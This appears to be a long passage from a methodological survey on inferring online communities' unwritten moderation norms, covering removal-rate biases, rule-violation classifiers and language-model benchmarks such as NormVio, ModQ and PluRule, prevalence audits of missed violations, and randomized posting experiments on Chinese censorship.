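A higher removal rate would not prove that moderators object to the word, either. People often mention moderators when a discussion has already gone wrong, and moderators may then remove the whole discussion. On gaming forums, "mod" also means a modification to a game, so *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance* used a separate classifier to filter out that meaning. The 50 test comments may also have been unusual inputs for the classifiers for reasons unrelated to moderators, since Kim and colleagues do not report testing 50 similar comments without the word.

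That comparison would be easy to make, but a better one would use a complete stream of comments to compare the removal rate of neutral remarks about moderators with that of other comments in the same discussions. If the difference disappeared, the classifiers would have learned where people talk about moderators. If it remained among comments that human moderators had individually reviewed, an unwritten rule would be the more likely explanation. On the present evidence, criticising moderators is risky in many subreddits, but a rule against mentioning them politely remains unproven.

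## Predicting violations from written rules and past decisions

A moderator reviewing reported comments doesn't need a full list of her community's norms if a program can identify which comments break a rule, and which rule they break. The program can use the written rules, the comment's context (such as its thread and community), and precedents, which are past moderation decisions used as examples for judging new cases. Testing how much each of these improves the predictions is also a way to study unwritten norms. If precedents help a program that already has the written rules, they probably contain information the rules leave out.

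### Moderators' explanations as labels

To train or test such a program, researchers need comments labelled with the rule they broke, which collections of removed comments seldom include. In *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations* (2021), Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues took the labels from moderators' replies. They collected up to 500 recent comments by each moderator of the 100,000 subreddits with the most subscribers, and kept those that replied to a removed comment and either cited a rule by number or repeated its exact text. The Pushshift archive still had about 20,000 of the removed comments, but another 21,000 were missing. The resulting dataset, NormVio, also includes for comparison 32,000 conversations without moderator intervention from the same posts.

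The written rules in NormVio are a poor guide to what moderators most often enforce in public. Formatting rules make up 26% of the rules but only 7% of the violations, while incivility rules make up 14% of the rules and 51% of the violations. Incivility may be more common than formatting mistakes. But moderators may also leave formatting to AutoModerator or feel less need to explain those removals, in which case the removals would be missing from the data.

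The researchers trained one classifier for each of nine types of violation and varied its input. Adding the name of the subreddit to the comment helped most. Adding the earlier conversation had mixed results, though it helped with formatting violations. In one example, a user posts a product link that could be either a formatting violation or spam. The previous message, in which the same user asks where to buy the product, shows that the link is spam.

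Adding the subreddit's name helped most clearly with harassment. A classifier given only the comment found 39 of the 205 harassment violations in the test data, while one also given the name found 144. False alarms fell from 171 to 43. However, 106 of the 154 false alarms that the name corrected were comments that moderators had removed for incivility. For example, when one player called another a stupid idiot on r/classicwow, a forum about an online game, the moderator cited the civility rule because the subreddit has no separate rule on harassment. Park and colleagues suggest that the classifier had learned which rules each subreddit has. This helps it predict which rule a moderator will cite, but the results don't show that it has learned how much rudeness a subreddit allows.

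### Choosing among a community's rules

A classifier for nine broad types can't identify which of a community's rules a user broke. In *Asking for It*, Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2026) present ModQ, a program that receives a comment and all of the community's rules and has to pick the rule a moderator would apply or decide that the comment is safe. One version marks the relevant passage in the list of rules, and the other scores the comment against each rule and chooses the highest-scoring one. Both build on BERT, so they are small enough for a volunteer with modest equipment to run. During training, the researchers shuffled and renumbered the rules and left one out at random, so that the passage-marking version could not just memorise which rule number people break most often.

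The researchers trained ModQ on NormVio and on a new collection from Lemmy, the Reddit-like software with public moderation logs. The Lemmy data contain 19,016 removed comments and 21,518 others from 413 communities. They improve on NormVio because the log includes a moderator's reason even if she never replied to the comment. The log also preserves the community's description as it stood at the time, so the researchers could match each removal to the rules then in force. In 80% of cases the moderator had cited a rule by number. For the rest, the researchers matched the wording of the reason to that of a rule, and found no mistakes in a sample of 50 matches. They extracted the rules from each description with a language model, which was right about 87% of the time.

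The version of ModQ that scores each rule did best. Its macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) for telling safe comments from violations was about 0.87 on Lemmy and 0.86 on Reddit. A much simpler program, which only counts words and was trained separately on each community, scored 0.76 on Lemmy but 0.28 on Reddit. It probably did worse on Reddit because a program that learns each community from scratch needs many examples from each, and the Reddit data has about 22 comments per community, compared with about 98 for Lemmy.

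To compare ModQ with earlier programs, Samory and colleagues grouped the rules into categories and counted a prediction as correct if it fell into the right category, so these scores do not show how often ModQ chose the right rule. Confusing two rules about spam, for example, would not lower a program's score. The Reddit test was also easier than real moderation because the researchers could reconstruct only the rules that moderators had cited somewhere in the data, which left an average of three per subreddit to choose from.

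To see whether ModQ could work in a new community, it was tested on 20 Lemmy communities whose data had all been held back from training, and separately on 20 held-back rules. Its scores fell in both tests, but it still outperformed earlier programs in nearly every category. So ModQ had learned something about how rule texts relate to violations that applies across communities. This is presumably what communities have in common, such as what counts as an insult. A program can't learn an unwritten exception that exists in only one community from data on the others.

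ModQ's most common mistake was to classify a violation as safe, especially for rules on incivility, content and format. A moderator who used it to flag comments would therefore miss many borderline cases.

### PluRule

*PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test for general-purpose language models. It contains 13,371 pairs of Reddit comments from 1,989 communities, with 2,885 different rules. In each pair, one comment got a moderator's reply citing a rule, and the other, from the same discussion, got no such reply. The model receives each comment with the subreddit's description and all its rules, and must name the rule the comment broke or answer that it broke none.

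The researchers began with about nine million comments by human moderators. They converted each comment and each rule into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how similar each comment was to every rule of its subreddit. They matched a comment to a rule if the similarity exceeded 0.79, and discarded the comment if more than one rule scored above 0.75. This left 672,493 matches. They could not assemble a complete pair for most of these, usually because some text or user had been deleted, which left 16,289 pairs. A language model then checked whether the moderator was declaring a violation or only discussing the rule, and 82.1% of the pairs passed.

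Three of the researchers also read 100 of the moderators' comments and decided for themselves which rule each one cited. The automatic labels agreed with them in 96 cases. This confirms that the labels record which rule the moderators cited, but the three did not judge whether the users' comments broke the rules.

Half of the comments are violations, so a program that always answers "no rules broken" scores 50%. GPT-5.2, the strongest model tested, scored about 58%. It identified the right rule for 43% of the violations and correctly classified 73% of the compliant comments. The open Qwen models scored between 37% and 52%.

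The 50% baseline makes GPT-5.2 look worse than it is in one respect, because a program that always answers "no rules broken" never identifies a violation. GPT-5.2 named the right rule for 43% of violations, compared with about 12% for random guessing, given that subreddits in the data have 7.5 rules on average. But it also wrongly flagged 27% of the compliant comments. At these rates, in an ordinary stream of 1,000 comments with 50 violations, it would name the right rule for about 21 violations and wrongly flag about 260 other comments. There might be fewer false alarms in practice, because the compliant comments in PluRule come from discussions where somebody else broke a rule and may be unusually heated.

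Context helped only a little. GPT-5.2 scored 55.0% with just the comment and the rules, and 57.7% when it also had the thread, the original post and labels showing who wrote what. Adding images made no difference. A person would expect the thread to matter a good deal, so the models may be using it badly.

GPT-5.2 scored 69% on civility rules and 63% on self-promotion, but 43% on rules against low-effort comments and 44% on relevance. Kachwala and colleagues conclude that models recognise violations of universal norms but struggle with local ones, as Kim and colleagues had found with ChatGPT. This is plausible, since a model can learn what an insult is from almost any text, but what counts as low effort depends on the forum. The evidence is thin, though. Mazzoni and Failla (2026) reran the test with other programs in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, and they list only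 21 pairs of comments for low-effort rules. With 42 comments, a score of 43% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so it may not be below the baseline. Across all kinds of rules, how widespread a rule is correlated only weakly with how well a model applied it, and the correlation was statistically significant for only one of the Qwen models.

Some of the errors are also debatable. In a discussion about a hotel in Santa Monica, a user tells another user that he must work for the hotel's owner and adds a crude insult about the owner. GPT-5.2 chose the rule on respecting other users. The correct answer was a rule against calling people paid shills because they disagree. The comment seems to break both rules, but the test accepts only the one the moderator cited.

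Stronger general-purpose models have appeared since GPT-5.2. The newest PluRule scores seem to be those Mazzoni and Failla published in October 2026. These scores are for two programs of a different kind and do not show a clear advance.

### How PluRule selects its cases

PluRule covers only violations that a moderator explained in public and whose text survived. Kachwala and colleagues excluded every discussion with removed or deleted text. The remaining violations must be comments that moderators criticised but left up, or that the archive copied before moderators removed them. Moderators often remove serious violations without explanation, so the researchers expect the data to lean towards milder ones. Communities whose moderators don't explain their decisions in public are hardly represented.

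In PluRule, "compliant" means only that no moderator acted on the comment. When several comments could serve as the compliant half of a pair, PluRule favoured those that shared more of the thread with the violation, and then those with lower scores from voters, on the reasoning that low-scoring comments were unpopular but still within the rules. Low-scoring comments are a risky choice because few people, and perhaps no moderator, may have read them. But a moderator had certainly been in the same discussion, and was more likely to have seen the comment than one in a thread she never opened.

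The researchers also had to match moderators' comments from before March 2023 to rules they downloaded in November 2025, because Reddit provides only current rules. Their method can match a comment to a rule that has since been renumbered or reworded, but not to one that the community has abolished. The rules given to a model may include some that did not exist when the moderator made her decision.

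According to Mazzoni and Failla's counts, six of the 1,989 communities supply 6,371 pairs, nearly half of the total, while 1,128 communities have only one pair each. The researchers put all of these single pairs into the test set, so it covers a wide range of communities, but a program has no past decisions from those 1,128 to learn from.

### Adding past decisions

Mazzoni and Failla tested what precedents add when a model already has the written rules. They used Jev and Laya, two "System One Models", which read ordinary language but return a choice and a probability instead of text. In one condition, the model received the comment and all the subreddit's rules. In another, it also received the five most similar comments from the same subreddit, with the decision on each. The possible answers were the same in both conditions, so a difference in results should come from the precedents.

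They began with the six largest communities, which include r/changemyview and forums about Excel, Pokémon trading and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. The table also includes a condition with precedents but no written rules.

| Program and information | Exact accuracy | Violations with the right rule named | Compliant comments cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, rules only | 52.7% | 37.1% | 68.3% |
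| Jev, rules and precedents | 65.1% | 62.3% | 67.8% |
| Jev, precedents only | 72.5% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Laya, rules only | 38.1% | 1.6% | 74.5% |
| Laya, rules and precedents | 36.7% | 5.4% | 67.9% |
| Laya, precedents only | 46.9% | 28.6% | 65.2% |

With precedents, Jev's exact accuracy rose by 12.35 points. All of the gain came from violations, since Jev cleared about as many compliant comments as before. Roughly half of the gain came from flagging more violations and half from choosing the right rule more often. Jev flagged 60.4% of the violations with the rules alone and 74.4% with precedents. Among the violations it flagged, the share matched to the right rule rose from about three in five to about five in six. Some of what the program learned was which rule moderators like to cite, as with the subreddit names in NormVio.

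Jev had an easier question in the condition without written rules, so its 72.5% there doesn't show that it does better without them. It could choose only among the rules that appeared in the five precedents, or answer that no rule was broken. If all five precedents were compliant, "no rule was broken" was the only possible answer.

For these six communities, the precedents could come from anywhere in the dataset except the pair being tested. Mazzoni and Failla therefore repeated the comparison on 637 test pairs, using precedents only from the training data. Jev, which received a fuller version of each comment in this run, improved from 56.1% to 67.5%, so the gain doesn't depend on access to the test cases.

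On PluRule's full test set, the gain was only 5.2 points, from 48.4% to 53.6%. A likely reason is the shortage of precedents. The 1,128 communities with a single pair make up about 40% of the test set and had no precedents to retrieve. If their results did not change, the average gain for the other communities was nearly nine points. For low-effort rules, the precedents included the right rule in only 19% of the pairs, and Jev's accuracy did not change. A new or small community, which has the fewest experienced moderators, would therefore get the least help from this method.

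Jev's best score on the full test set was 58.9%, slightly above GPT-5.2's. It reached this score when given only precedents, mostly by answering that no rule was broken, and it named the right rule for only 26% of violations. When given the full list of rules and precedents, it named the right rule for 44% of violations, about as often as GPT-5.2 did, although Jev did not see the thread.

Laya benefited much less from precedents. Its accuracy fell by 1.4 points in the six large communities and rose by 1.4 on the full test set, and it still named the right rule for only about one violation in twenty. The benefit evidently depends on whether a program can use precedents, and the study tested only two programs, which is too few to tell which is more typical.

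### Which examples to show

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) studied Bluesky, a social network that publishes its moderation labels. They gave several models either Bluesky's written policy or examples of its past decisions, and found no overall advantage for the examples. On 1,000 random posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.60 with the full policy and 0.59 with examples. Only about 27 of these posts (2.7%) were violations, so the test could have detected only a large difference.

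How they wrote the policy made more difference. With only a short description of each label, the models flagged far too many posts. Adding specific instructions on what each label covers and excludes roughly halved the number of flags and improved F1 by up to 25%. These instructions came from the company that supplies Bluesky's automatic labels, because Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators use. Some norms that look unwritten to an outsider may therefore be written down in an unpublished manual.

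In this study, the most similar past cases worked less well as examples than typical ones because they led models to flag too many posts, particularly as rude. This seems to contradict the result for Jev, which also received the most similar cases. The explanation may be that similar cases help only if they include acceptable posts as well as violations. Majumdar and colleagues showed the models ten similar violations for each label, but their ten acceptable examples came from the accounts of news media, universities and other organisations. A rude joke would resemble the moderated posts more than the organisations' posts, so a model would be likely to flag it. Jev's precedents from PluRule could include comments from heated discussions in which no moderator had acted.

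The Bluesky test also differs from PluRule in who decided the right answers. Majumdar and colleagues labelled all the posts themselves, so a model got no credit for reproducing the platform's oversights, but they gave the models Bluesky's decisions as examples. When Mazzoni and Failla used the same posts, they took both the precedents and the right answers from the researchers' labels, and Jev's AUC rose from 0.893 to 0.936. Precedents may help more when the same people decided the examples and the test cases, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to prove this. For instance, Mazzoni and Failla replaced the images with written descriptions and mixed ordinary posts with the organisations' harmless ones, which resemble one another enough for a program to recognise them easily.

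### Norms and moderators' habits

Mazzoni and Failla's test on Facebook's hate speech policy gives some idea of how precedents work. The policy has 41 categories. With the written policy alone, Jev chose the exact category or correctly found no violation 29.4% of the time, and adding five similar examples raised this to 51.6%. When they withheld the policy and replaced the category names in the examples with arbitrary codes, Jev scored 52.5%, though the task was easier because it could choose only from the codes in the five examples. It was probably matching new sentences to similar old ones and copying their labels.

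Copying the decision from a similar case is a reasonable way to follow a norm, and new members do much the same when they watch what happens to other people's posts. An unwritten norm consists largely of how a community responds, so a program that predicts the response has learned much of the norm. But moderators' decisions also reflect who was on duty, which threads they read and whose side they sympathise with.

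A single precedent may reflect only one moderator's opinion. Moderators disagreed on about one case in seven in the public logs that Alipour and colleagues studied, so a program that drew five precedents at random from those logs would have a better than even chance of including a disputed one. When one human moderator reversed another, the one who made the final decision had served 51 days longer on average, so a program should at least use the final decision. Disputes are more common over trolling and organised raids from other communities than over spam and formatting, so precedents on spam and formatting are probably safer to rely on. Language models also did worse on disputed cases.

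Unlike disagreement between moderators, a habit that the whole team shares leaves no trace in the log, and a program tested on the team's own record will score higher for copying it. Suppose a political forum forbids insults, and people post 100 insults against each of two parties. The moderators act on 60 of those against the party they like and 10 of those against the other. A program that has learned the norm flags all 200 and agrees with the record on 70, or 35%. A program that has learned the habit flags only the insults against the favoured party. It agrees with the record on 60 of these and on the 90 insults against the other party that moderators left alone, or 75% of the total. Giving a program precedents would move it towards the second score, because the most similar past cases would show the same bias.

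Jev's improvement is therefore good evidence that adding past decisions to the current written rules helps predict what moderators will do. A newcomer who wants to keep her comments up needs to predict this. The improvement is weaker evidence that Jev understood the norm better, because the precedents and the right answers came from the same moderators. Mazzoni and Failla warn that precedents may reproduce past inconsistency or bias, though a moderator can inspect the cases that a program relied on.

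The labels also limit how high an accurate judge can score. If a tenth of PluRule's compliant comments were violations that nobody acted on, a perfect judge of the norms would flag them and score at most 95%. Such mislabeling wouldn't explain why GPT-5.2 scored 58%, but some of the comments it seemed to flag wrongly may be real violations.

When they published NormVio, Park and colleagues suggested separating shared norms from personal habits by testing a program on moderators whose decisions it has never seen. A program that uses precedents would retrieve cases decided by some members of a team and predict the decisions of the others. If the gain from using precedents disappeared, the program had learned individual habits, but if it remained, the team at least agreed, although its members might still share a bias or overlook the same threads. The public logs identify the moderator behind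 each action, so researchers could already run this test on the communities that publish them. To check the program's predictions about comments on which nobody acted, they would need moderators to judge those comments afresh.

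## Measuring what moderators miss and testing an inferred rule

An auditor can estimate the detection rate, which the removal record cannot supply, by reading a random sample of the retained comments. In the earlier example of 100,000 comments, moderators removed 500 violations and left 99,310 comments up. If the auditor reads 1,000 of those and finds 45 violations, about 4,500 violations remain up, so the moderators caught roughly a tenth of all violations.

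An audit like this shows how much moderators miss, but not what made them remove a post. A researcher can learn more about that by comparing how different moderators treat similar posts. She can learn the most from posts she writes herself and distributes at random.

### Auditing retained comments

In *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, Park, Seering and Bernstein audited 97 large subreddits in two periods, May 2016 to March 2017 and the last three weeks of December 2020. They looked for violations of the eight macro norms, which moderators enforce across most of Reddit. They widened the norm against hate speech to include ethnic and religious groups, and the norm about Donald Trump to cover inflammatory political claims from any side.

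Most comments break no rule, so the researchers used classifiers to find likely violations for people to check. Like Chandrasekharan and colleagues, they trained one classifier for each subreddit and ran all of them on every sampled comment. They flagged a comment if at least 80 of the 97 classifiers predicted its removal. They set this threshold low because they preferred false alarms to missed violations. Only about one in five flagged comments was a violation.

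Thirty-one workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, checked the flagged comments. Each worker first practised on 30 comments and had to agree closely with the researchers on the last ten. Three workers judged each comment without knowing that a program had flagged it, and the majority decided. They judged 32 flagged comments from each subreddit for the first period and eight for the second. The first author also read comments that the classifiers had not flagged and found that 1% were violations.

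The share of violations among retained comments is then

P(violation) = P(flagged) × P(violation | flagged) + P(not flagged) × P(violation | not flagged)

In one run of the calculation for r/videos, the classifiers flagged 25% of the comments, and about 20% of those were violations. Counting 1% of the remaining 75% as violations too gives an overall violation rate of 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.01, or about 5.8%.

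Park, Seering and Bernstein describe their classifiers as having a recall of 0.99. But the 1% they measured is the share of unflagged comments that are violations, whereas recall is the share of violations that the classifiers flag. For r/videos, recall would be 5.0/5.75, or about 87%. This does not affect the prevalence estimate, because the formula adds the overlooked violations back in.

The estimate depends on the 1%, and the evidence for that figure is somewhat weak. The paper describes the unflagged sample as 400 comments in one place and 1,000 in another. If the author found four violations in 400, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.5%, although a second sample of 400 from 2020 gave a similar result, 1.25%. The researchers also applied the same 1% to every subreddit. The lowest estimates, such as 0.90% for r/AskHistorians and 1.10% for r/science, may therefore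 reflect little more than this assumption. If the classifiers leave 90% of a subreddit's comments unflagged, the formula gives an estimate of 0.9% even if the workers find no violations there.

The researchers used a bootstrap to account for chance in which comments they sampled and which of those the workers checked. A bootstrap estimates how far a result might vary by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data already collected. In each of 1,000 rounds, the researchers drew with replacement from the 5,000 classified comments for each subreddit, from the workers' judgments and from the unflagged comments, then recalculated the share of violations. The confidence interval is the middle 95% of the results.

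They estimated that 6.25% of retained comments were violations in 2016–17 (interval 5.36% to 7.13%) and 4.28% in December 2020 (2.50% to 6.26%). The paper's introduction gives 6.39% and 4.44% instead. These figures probably come from an earlier run of the bootstrap, since the abstract and results section agree and the differences are much smaller than the intervals. The abstract refers to "all comments" while the results cover only retained ones, but this can't explain the different figures, because including removed comments would raise the first figure to about 6.5%.

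The classifiers added surprisingly little precision to the estimate of the overall share. The workers judged 3,104 flagged comments for 2016–17, and the interval would have been about as narrow if they had judged a plain random sample of the same size. The classifiers helped more in comparing kinds of violation, because a fifth of the flagged comments were violations, compared with about a sixteenth of all retained comments.

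### Violations removed and comments removed

The workers also judged 776 removed comments from 2016–17 and 188 from December 2020. Park, Seering and Bernstein combined these judgments with the estimates for retained comments and concluded that moderators had removed 4.86% of violations in the first period and 10.54% in the second.

These rates are easy to confuse with the share of all comments that moderators remove. The published totals and rates for 2016–17 imply roughly the following numbers, in millions of comments.

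| | Removed | Retained | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of macro norms | 0.8 | 15.8 | 16.6 |
| Other comments | 2.0 | 236.9 | 238.9 |
| All comments | 2.8 | 252.6 | 255.5 |

Moderators removed 4.9% of the violations but 1.1% of all comments. About 28% of the comments they removed broke a macro norm. The rest presumably broke local rules, such as those against jokes, or broke no rule. The numbers are approximate because the removals come from 100 subreddits and the retained comments from 97. The collection also omits replies that moderators removed along with the parent comment, but including these would hardly bring the overall removal rate above 2%.

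Kim and colleagues' figure of about 5% for the share of comments moderators remove therefore looks too high for these subreddits, so their phrase scores correspond to even lower chances of removal than that rate would imply.

The two detection rates have no confidence intervals, but the intervals for prevalence can be used to estimate rough ranges. If violations made up 2.50% to 6.26% of retained comments in December 2020, moderators caught between 7% and 17% of violations. The same calculation for 2016–17 gives 4.3% to 5.6%, so detection probably improved, although three weeks in December may not represent the whole year.

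Moderators also caught a far larger share of some kinds of violation than of others. In 2016–17 they removed 34.5% of pornographic links and 26.2% of comments abusing or criticising moderators, but only 4.3% of inflammatory political claims and 4.1% of misogynistic or vulgar comments. This is direct evidence against the assumption that moderators are equally likely to catch every violation. An observer who compared only removal counts would overestimate the ratio of pornographic links to misogynistic or vulgar comments by a factor of about eight. She could correct this error by using the detection rates as propensity scores.

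### Who decides what moderators missed

The workers judged whether a comment broke a general norm without seeing its thread. The subreddit's own moderators might have read the same comment and allowed it. The estimated share of violations was 14.46% in r/politics, where moderators may well tolerate inflammatory political claims. Park, Seering and Bernstein acknowledge this problem and recalculated the overall share without 17 political and sexual subreddits. It was still 5.26%, so tolerance in those communities does not explain most of the result. However, forums on other subjects may also tolerate a lot of swearing and mockery.

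The detection rate can change considerably depending on who judges the comments. If the moderators would have approved half of the 15.8 million retained comments counted as violations in the table, they would have missed only 7.9 million and caught about 9% of violations instead of 5%. The workers' standard also undercounts in some cases, because it leaves out violations of local rules and comments that are offensive only in context.

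The moderators' judgment is the better standard for inferring a community's norms, because the removal formula describes what moderators do with a post after reviewing it. The workers' judgments are more useful for estimating how much abuse readers see.

*Crossmod* (2019) describes a program that recommends comments for removal, using many classifiers trained on past decisions from different subreddits. Its designers interviewed 11 moderators from ten subreddits and then ran the program on simulated live conversations from two very large subreddits. Moderators who judged comments that had stayed up said they would have removed nearly all of those that Crossmod flagged, which makes them missed violations by the moderators' own standard. But a program that relies on agreement among many communities tends to select the most obvious violations, so the test is weaker evidence about borderline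 comments.

Moderators don't always agree with one another. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) cites two studies in which moderators reviewed old comments from large discussion subreddits. Two moderators judging the same comment disagreed 23% of the time in one study and 13% in the other. Their judgments differed from what had happened to the comments more often, in 28% and 26% of cases. Some of the additional disagreement may come from violations that no moderator had reviewed at the time.

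### Using differences among decision-makers

Differences among decision-makers can help with selective labels, such as the missing outcomes of defendants denied bail. If a court assigns cases at random, strict and lenient judges see similar defendants, and the lenient judges release some whom the strict ones would have detained. The later behavior of those defendants is evidence about the outcomes missing from the strict judges' records.

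*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) treats the assignment of a judge as an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects whether an outcome is recorded but is otherwise unconnected with the outcome. On a forum, the outcome is whether moderators would remove a comment after reviewing it, and the record contains this only for comments that somebody reviewed. The method therefore requires moderators who differ in how much they review.

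Suppose two moderators share a forum, and one of them, chosen at random, is on duty each night. The more active one reviews 60% of comments and removes 6% of all comments. The other reviews 20% and removes 3%. The first therefore removes 10% of the comments they review and the second removes 15%, perhaps because the second reads only comments that somebody has reported. But the more active moderator reviews an additional 40% of all comments and removes only an additional 3%, which suggests that about 7.5% of the additional comments reviewed are violations.

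Chen and colleagues' formula extends this calculation to any number of decision-makers. In terms of a forum, with a number standing for each moderator, it is

P(violation | x) = Cov(removed, moderator | x) / Cov(reviewed, moderator | x)

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities vary together. With the two moderators above, it reduces to 3/40.

The method assumes that moderators review different amounts and that who is on duty is unrelated to what people post. It also assumes that the choice of moderator affects the record only by changing which comments get reviewed. In court, differences in strictness make the method possible, and records of reoffending meet this last condition. Records of removals on a forum do not meet it if two moderators would decide the same comment differently, so differences in strictness undermine the method there.

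Applying the 7.5% to the whole forum requires a further assumption. A comment is more likely to be reviewed when the active moderator is on duty, and the size of this increase must be uncorrelated with the comment's chance of being a violation. If the extra comments she reads are mostly harmless ones that nobody reported, 7.5% will be too low for the whole forum. Chen and colleagues consider the conditions for an exact answer too strong, and they also derive bounds that hold without this last assumption.

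In the example, at least 6% of comments must be violations, because the active moderator removed that many. The share could be as high as 46% if every comment she did not review was also a violation. A third moderator who reviewed 95% of comments and removed 7% would narrow the range to between 7% and 12%. The bounds are therefore useful when one moderator reviews nearly everything, but that moderator's record alone would then give almost the same answer.

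### Moderators who choose their cases

Forums seldom assign cases to moderators at random. Koshy and colleagues point out that moderators choose which cases in the queue to decide, and that most logs contain only one decision per case because moderators rarely revisit old cases.

Suppose a new moderator handles the obvious spam and leaves the quarrels to a more experienced colleague. She removes 90% of the comments she judges, and her colleague removes 50%. She appears much stricter, though the two might agree on every comment. We can't tell from the log, because only one of them judged each comment. In interviews, moderators gave reasons for being selective about which cases they handled. One felt more reluctant to remove a comment when disagreeing with its author, and would have preferred to leave such cases to a group.

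Koshy and colleagues built Venire, a program that addresses the lack of second opinions. It learns from a subreddit's log to predict how each moderator would decide a comment, and recommends that several moderators vote when it predicts disagreement. To test it, the researchers needed comments with more than one judgment, so they paid 34 people to apply r/ChangeMyView's rule against rudeness and collected ten judgments on each of 200 comments. Sending 60% of these comments to a panel brought decisions about as close to the majority view as sending all of them. On a much larger collection of comments rated for toxicity, about 30% was enough. In 62% of cases, Venire correctly predicted whether the paid raters would be divided, which was about as accurate as a human rater.

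The paid raters received their comments at random, unlike real moderators, who choose which comments to review. When the researchers trained Venire on the subreddit's real log, they could compare its predictions only with decisions that moderators had chosen to make. They warn that this test can't show how well Venire predicts a moderator's view of the cases she avoids.

A team that used panels would start collecting several judgments per case. But if it sent panels only the cases likely to cause disagreement, the results would exaggerate how often its moderators disagree, so it would also need to send a random sample of cases to a second moderator. If that sample included retained comments that nobody had reported, the team could also use it to estimate the detection rate.

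### Posting at random on Chinese social media

A researcher who writes the posts herself can decide which features differ between them. In *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, King, Pan and Roberts (2014) used this method to test a rule they had inferred in an earlier study of more than 11 million posts from almost 1,400 Chinese websites. The rule was that censors tolerate criticism of the government but remove posts about collective action, such as protests, even if the posts support the government.

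The earlier study included only posts that had appeared on the web. After someone submits a post to a Chinese site, one of five things can happen:

- The site publishes it at once and leaves it up.
- The site publishes it at once and a censor removes it, usually within a day.
- The site holds it for review and then publishes it.
- The site holds it for review and never publishes it.
- The site blocks the account, so the user can't post at all.

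The earlier data contained nothing from the last two paths. If sites had been discarding most criticism before publication, the criticism that got through could have made them look more tolerant than they were.

King and colleagues opened two accounts on each of 100 sites, 20 run by the government, 25 by state-owned enterprises and 55 by private companies. Between April and July 2013, they submitted 1,200 posts in three rounds. Native speakers of Chinese wrote every post by hand, and no two were the same.

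The experiment varied whether a post concerned a collective action event and whether it supported or criticised the government, using all four combinations. In each round, an account submitted one post about a collective action event and one about another topic, with one supporting the government and the other criticising it. Which post took which side, the order of the posts and the events they discussed were all chosen at random. The same people wrote all four kinds of post, at similar length and with the same keywords, so differences in style or vocabulary could not easily explain the results.

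The four collective action events were the funeral of a Tibetan woman who had set herself on fire in protest, a village revolt over land that officials had taken for a golf course, a clash in Xinjiang that killed 24 people, and a new album by the artist and dissident Ai Weiwei. The album counted because the researchers' definition included people who had organised collective action in the past. The other topics included a rental tax, fines for driving through yellow lights and a stock market crash.

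Writing about a collective action event raised the probability of censorship by about 20 to 40 percentage points, depending on the event. Criticising the government made no clear difference. Supportive posts were censored slightly more often than critical ones on six of the 12 topics and slightly less often on the other six, and all but one of the confidence intervals for the difference included zero.

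### Why the earlier conclusion survived

The earlier study had missed a large part of the process. Of the 100 sites, 66 held at least some posts for review. The sites held 40% of all the posts the researchers submitted, and 63% of those held never appeared. About a quarter of the submissions therefore disappeared before an outside observer could have seen them.

This did not overturn the earlier conclusion because the sites chose posts for review with little regard to either factor. They mostly searched for keywords, and a word such as "corruption" appears in both praise of an anti-corruption policy and complaints about officials. In nine of the 12 topics, sites held supportive posts slightly more often than critical ones. King and colleagues estimate that the automated review accounted for only 0.3 percentage points of the effect of collective action on censorship, with an interval that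 included zero. The distinction between protests and other topics came from the human censors who read the posts.

Suppose sites discard a quarter of all posts before publication, regardless of topic, and censors later remove 50% of the published posts about protests and 20% of the other published posts. Someone who sees only the published posts finds a difference of 30 percentage points. Counting the discarded posts as well, sites and censors together suppress 62.5% of posts about protests and 40% of the others, a difference of 22.5 points. The observer overestimates the difference but correctly infers that posts about protests are more likely to be suppressed.

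Now suppose that sites discard 80% of critical posts and no supportive ones before publication, and that censors then remove 20% of all published posts. The observer finds the same removal rate for both kinds of post, yet sites and censors together suppress 84% of critical posts and only 20% of supportive ones. Published posts alone could not have shown which situation was closer to the truth. Researchers who copy comments from Reddit have the same problem with comments that AutoModerator removes before they can be copied.

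King and colleagues also checked their inferences about keywords. They set up a social media site that the public could not use and obtained the software that real sites run. The software offered many ways to filter posts, and the supplier's staff gave advice on censorship, such as hiring two or three censors for every 50,000 users. The researchers had inferred which words triggered review by comparing the posts that sites held with those they published at once. They then had a rare chance for outsiders to compare an inferred rule with the actual document, because they found a keyword list from April 2013 that a software supplier offered to its customers. The list included every word they had inferred that related to events before that date.

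They then tested the limits of the rule about collective action. Posts about a protest held only online were not noticeably more likely to disappear than posts on ordinary topics. Neither were posts about the annual demonstration in Hong Kong, which is outside the mainland, or posts about official corruption. Without these tests, an observer might have wrongly inferred a ban on any mention of protest.

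To study criticism of the country's leader, the researchers went back to observing other people's posts. They collected 82,280 posts about President Xi Jinping's meal at an ordinary steamed bun shop in Beijing. Censors removed about 18% of the critical posts and 14% of the supportive ones, a difference well within the margin of error. But this comparison covers only published posts, so like the earlier study, it misses any that were blocked before publication.

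The experimental results come from new accounts and four collective action events in 2013. Sites may have treated well-known writers differently, and their rules may have changed since.

### Experiments on volunteer forums

A similar experiment on a forum would measure how a post's content affects its chance of removal, but would not directly measure what moderators do after reviewing the post. Random assignment makes the threads, times and accounts comparable, but the content itself can still trigger a filter or provoke readers into reporting the post.

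Where moderators miss most violations, the experiment would also need many posts. At a detection rate of 5%, a researcher would have to post 59 forbidden comments to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one removed. If the rule concerned insults, she would have to insult 59 people to learn very little, and unpaid volunteers would have to deal with the comments.

King and colleagues had approval from their university's ethics board and also made it a rule to avoid disturbing the system they were studying wherever possible. They based their posts on what people were already writing, but neither the censors nor the readers had agreed to take part. Experimenting on people without their consent is easier to justify when a state conceals what it suppresses than when a researcher could ask a forum's moderators for permission.

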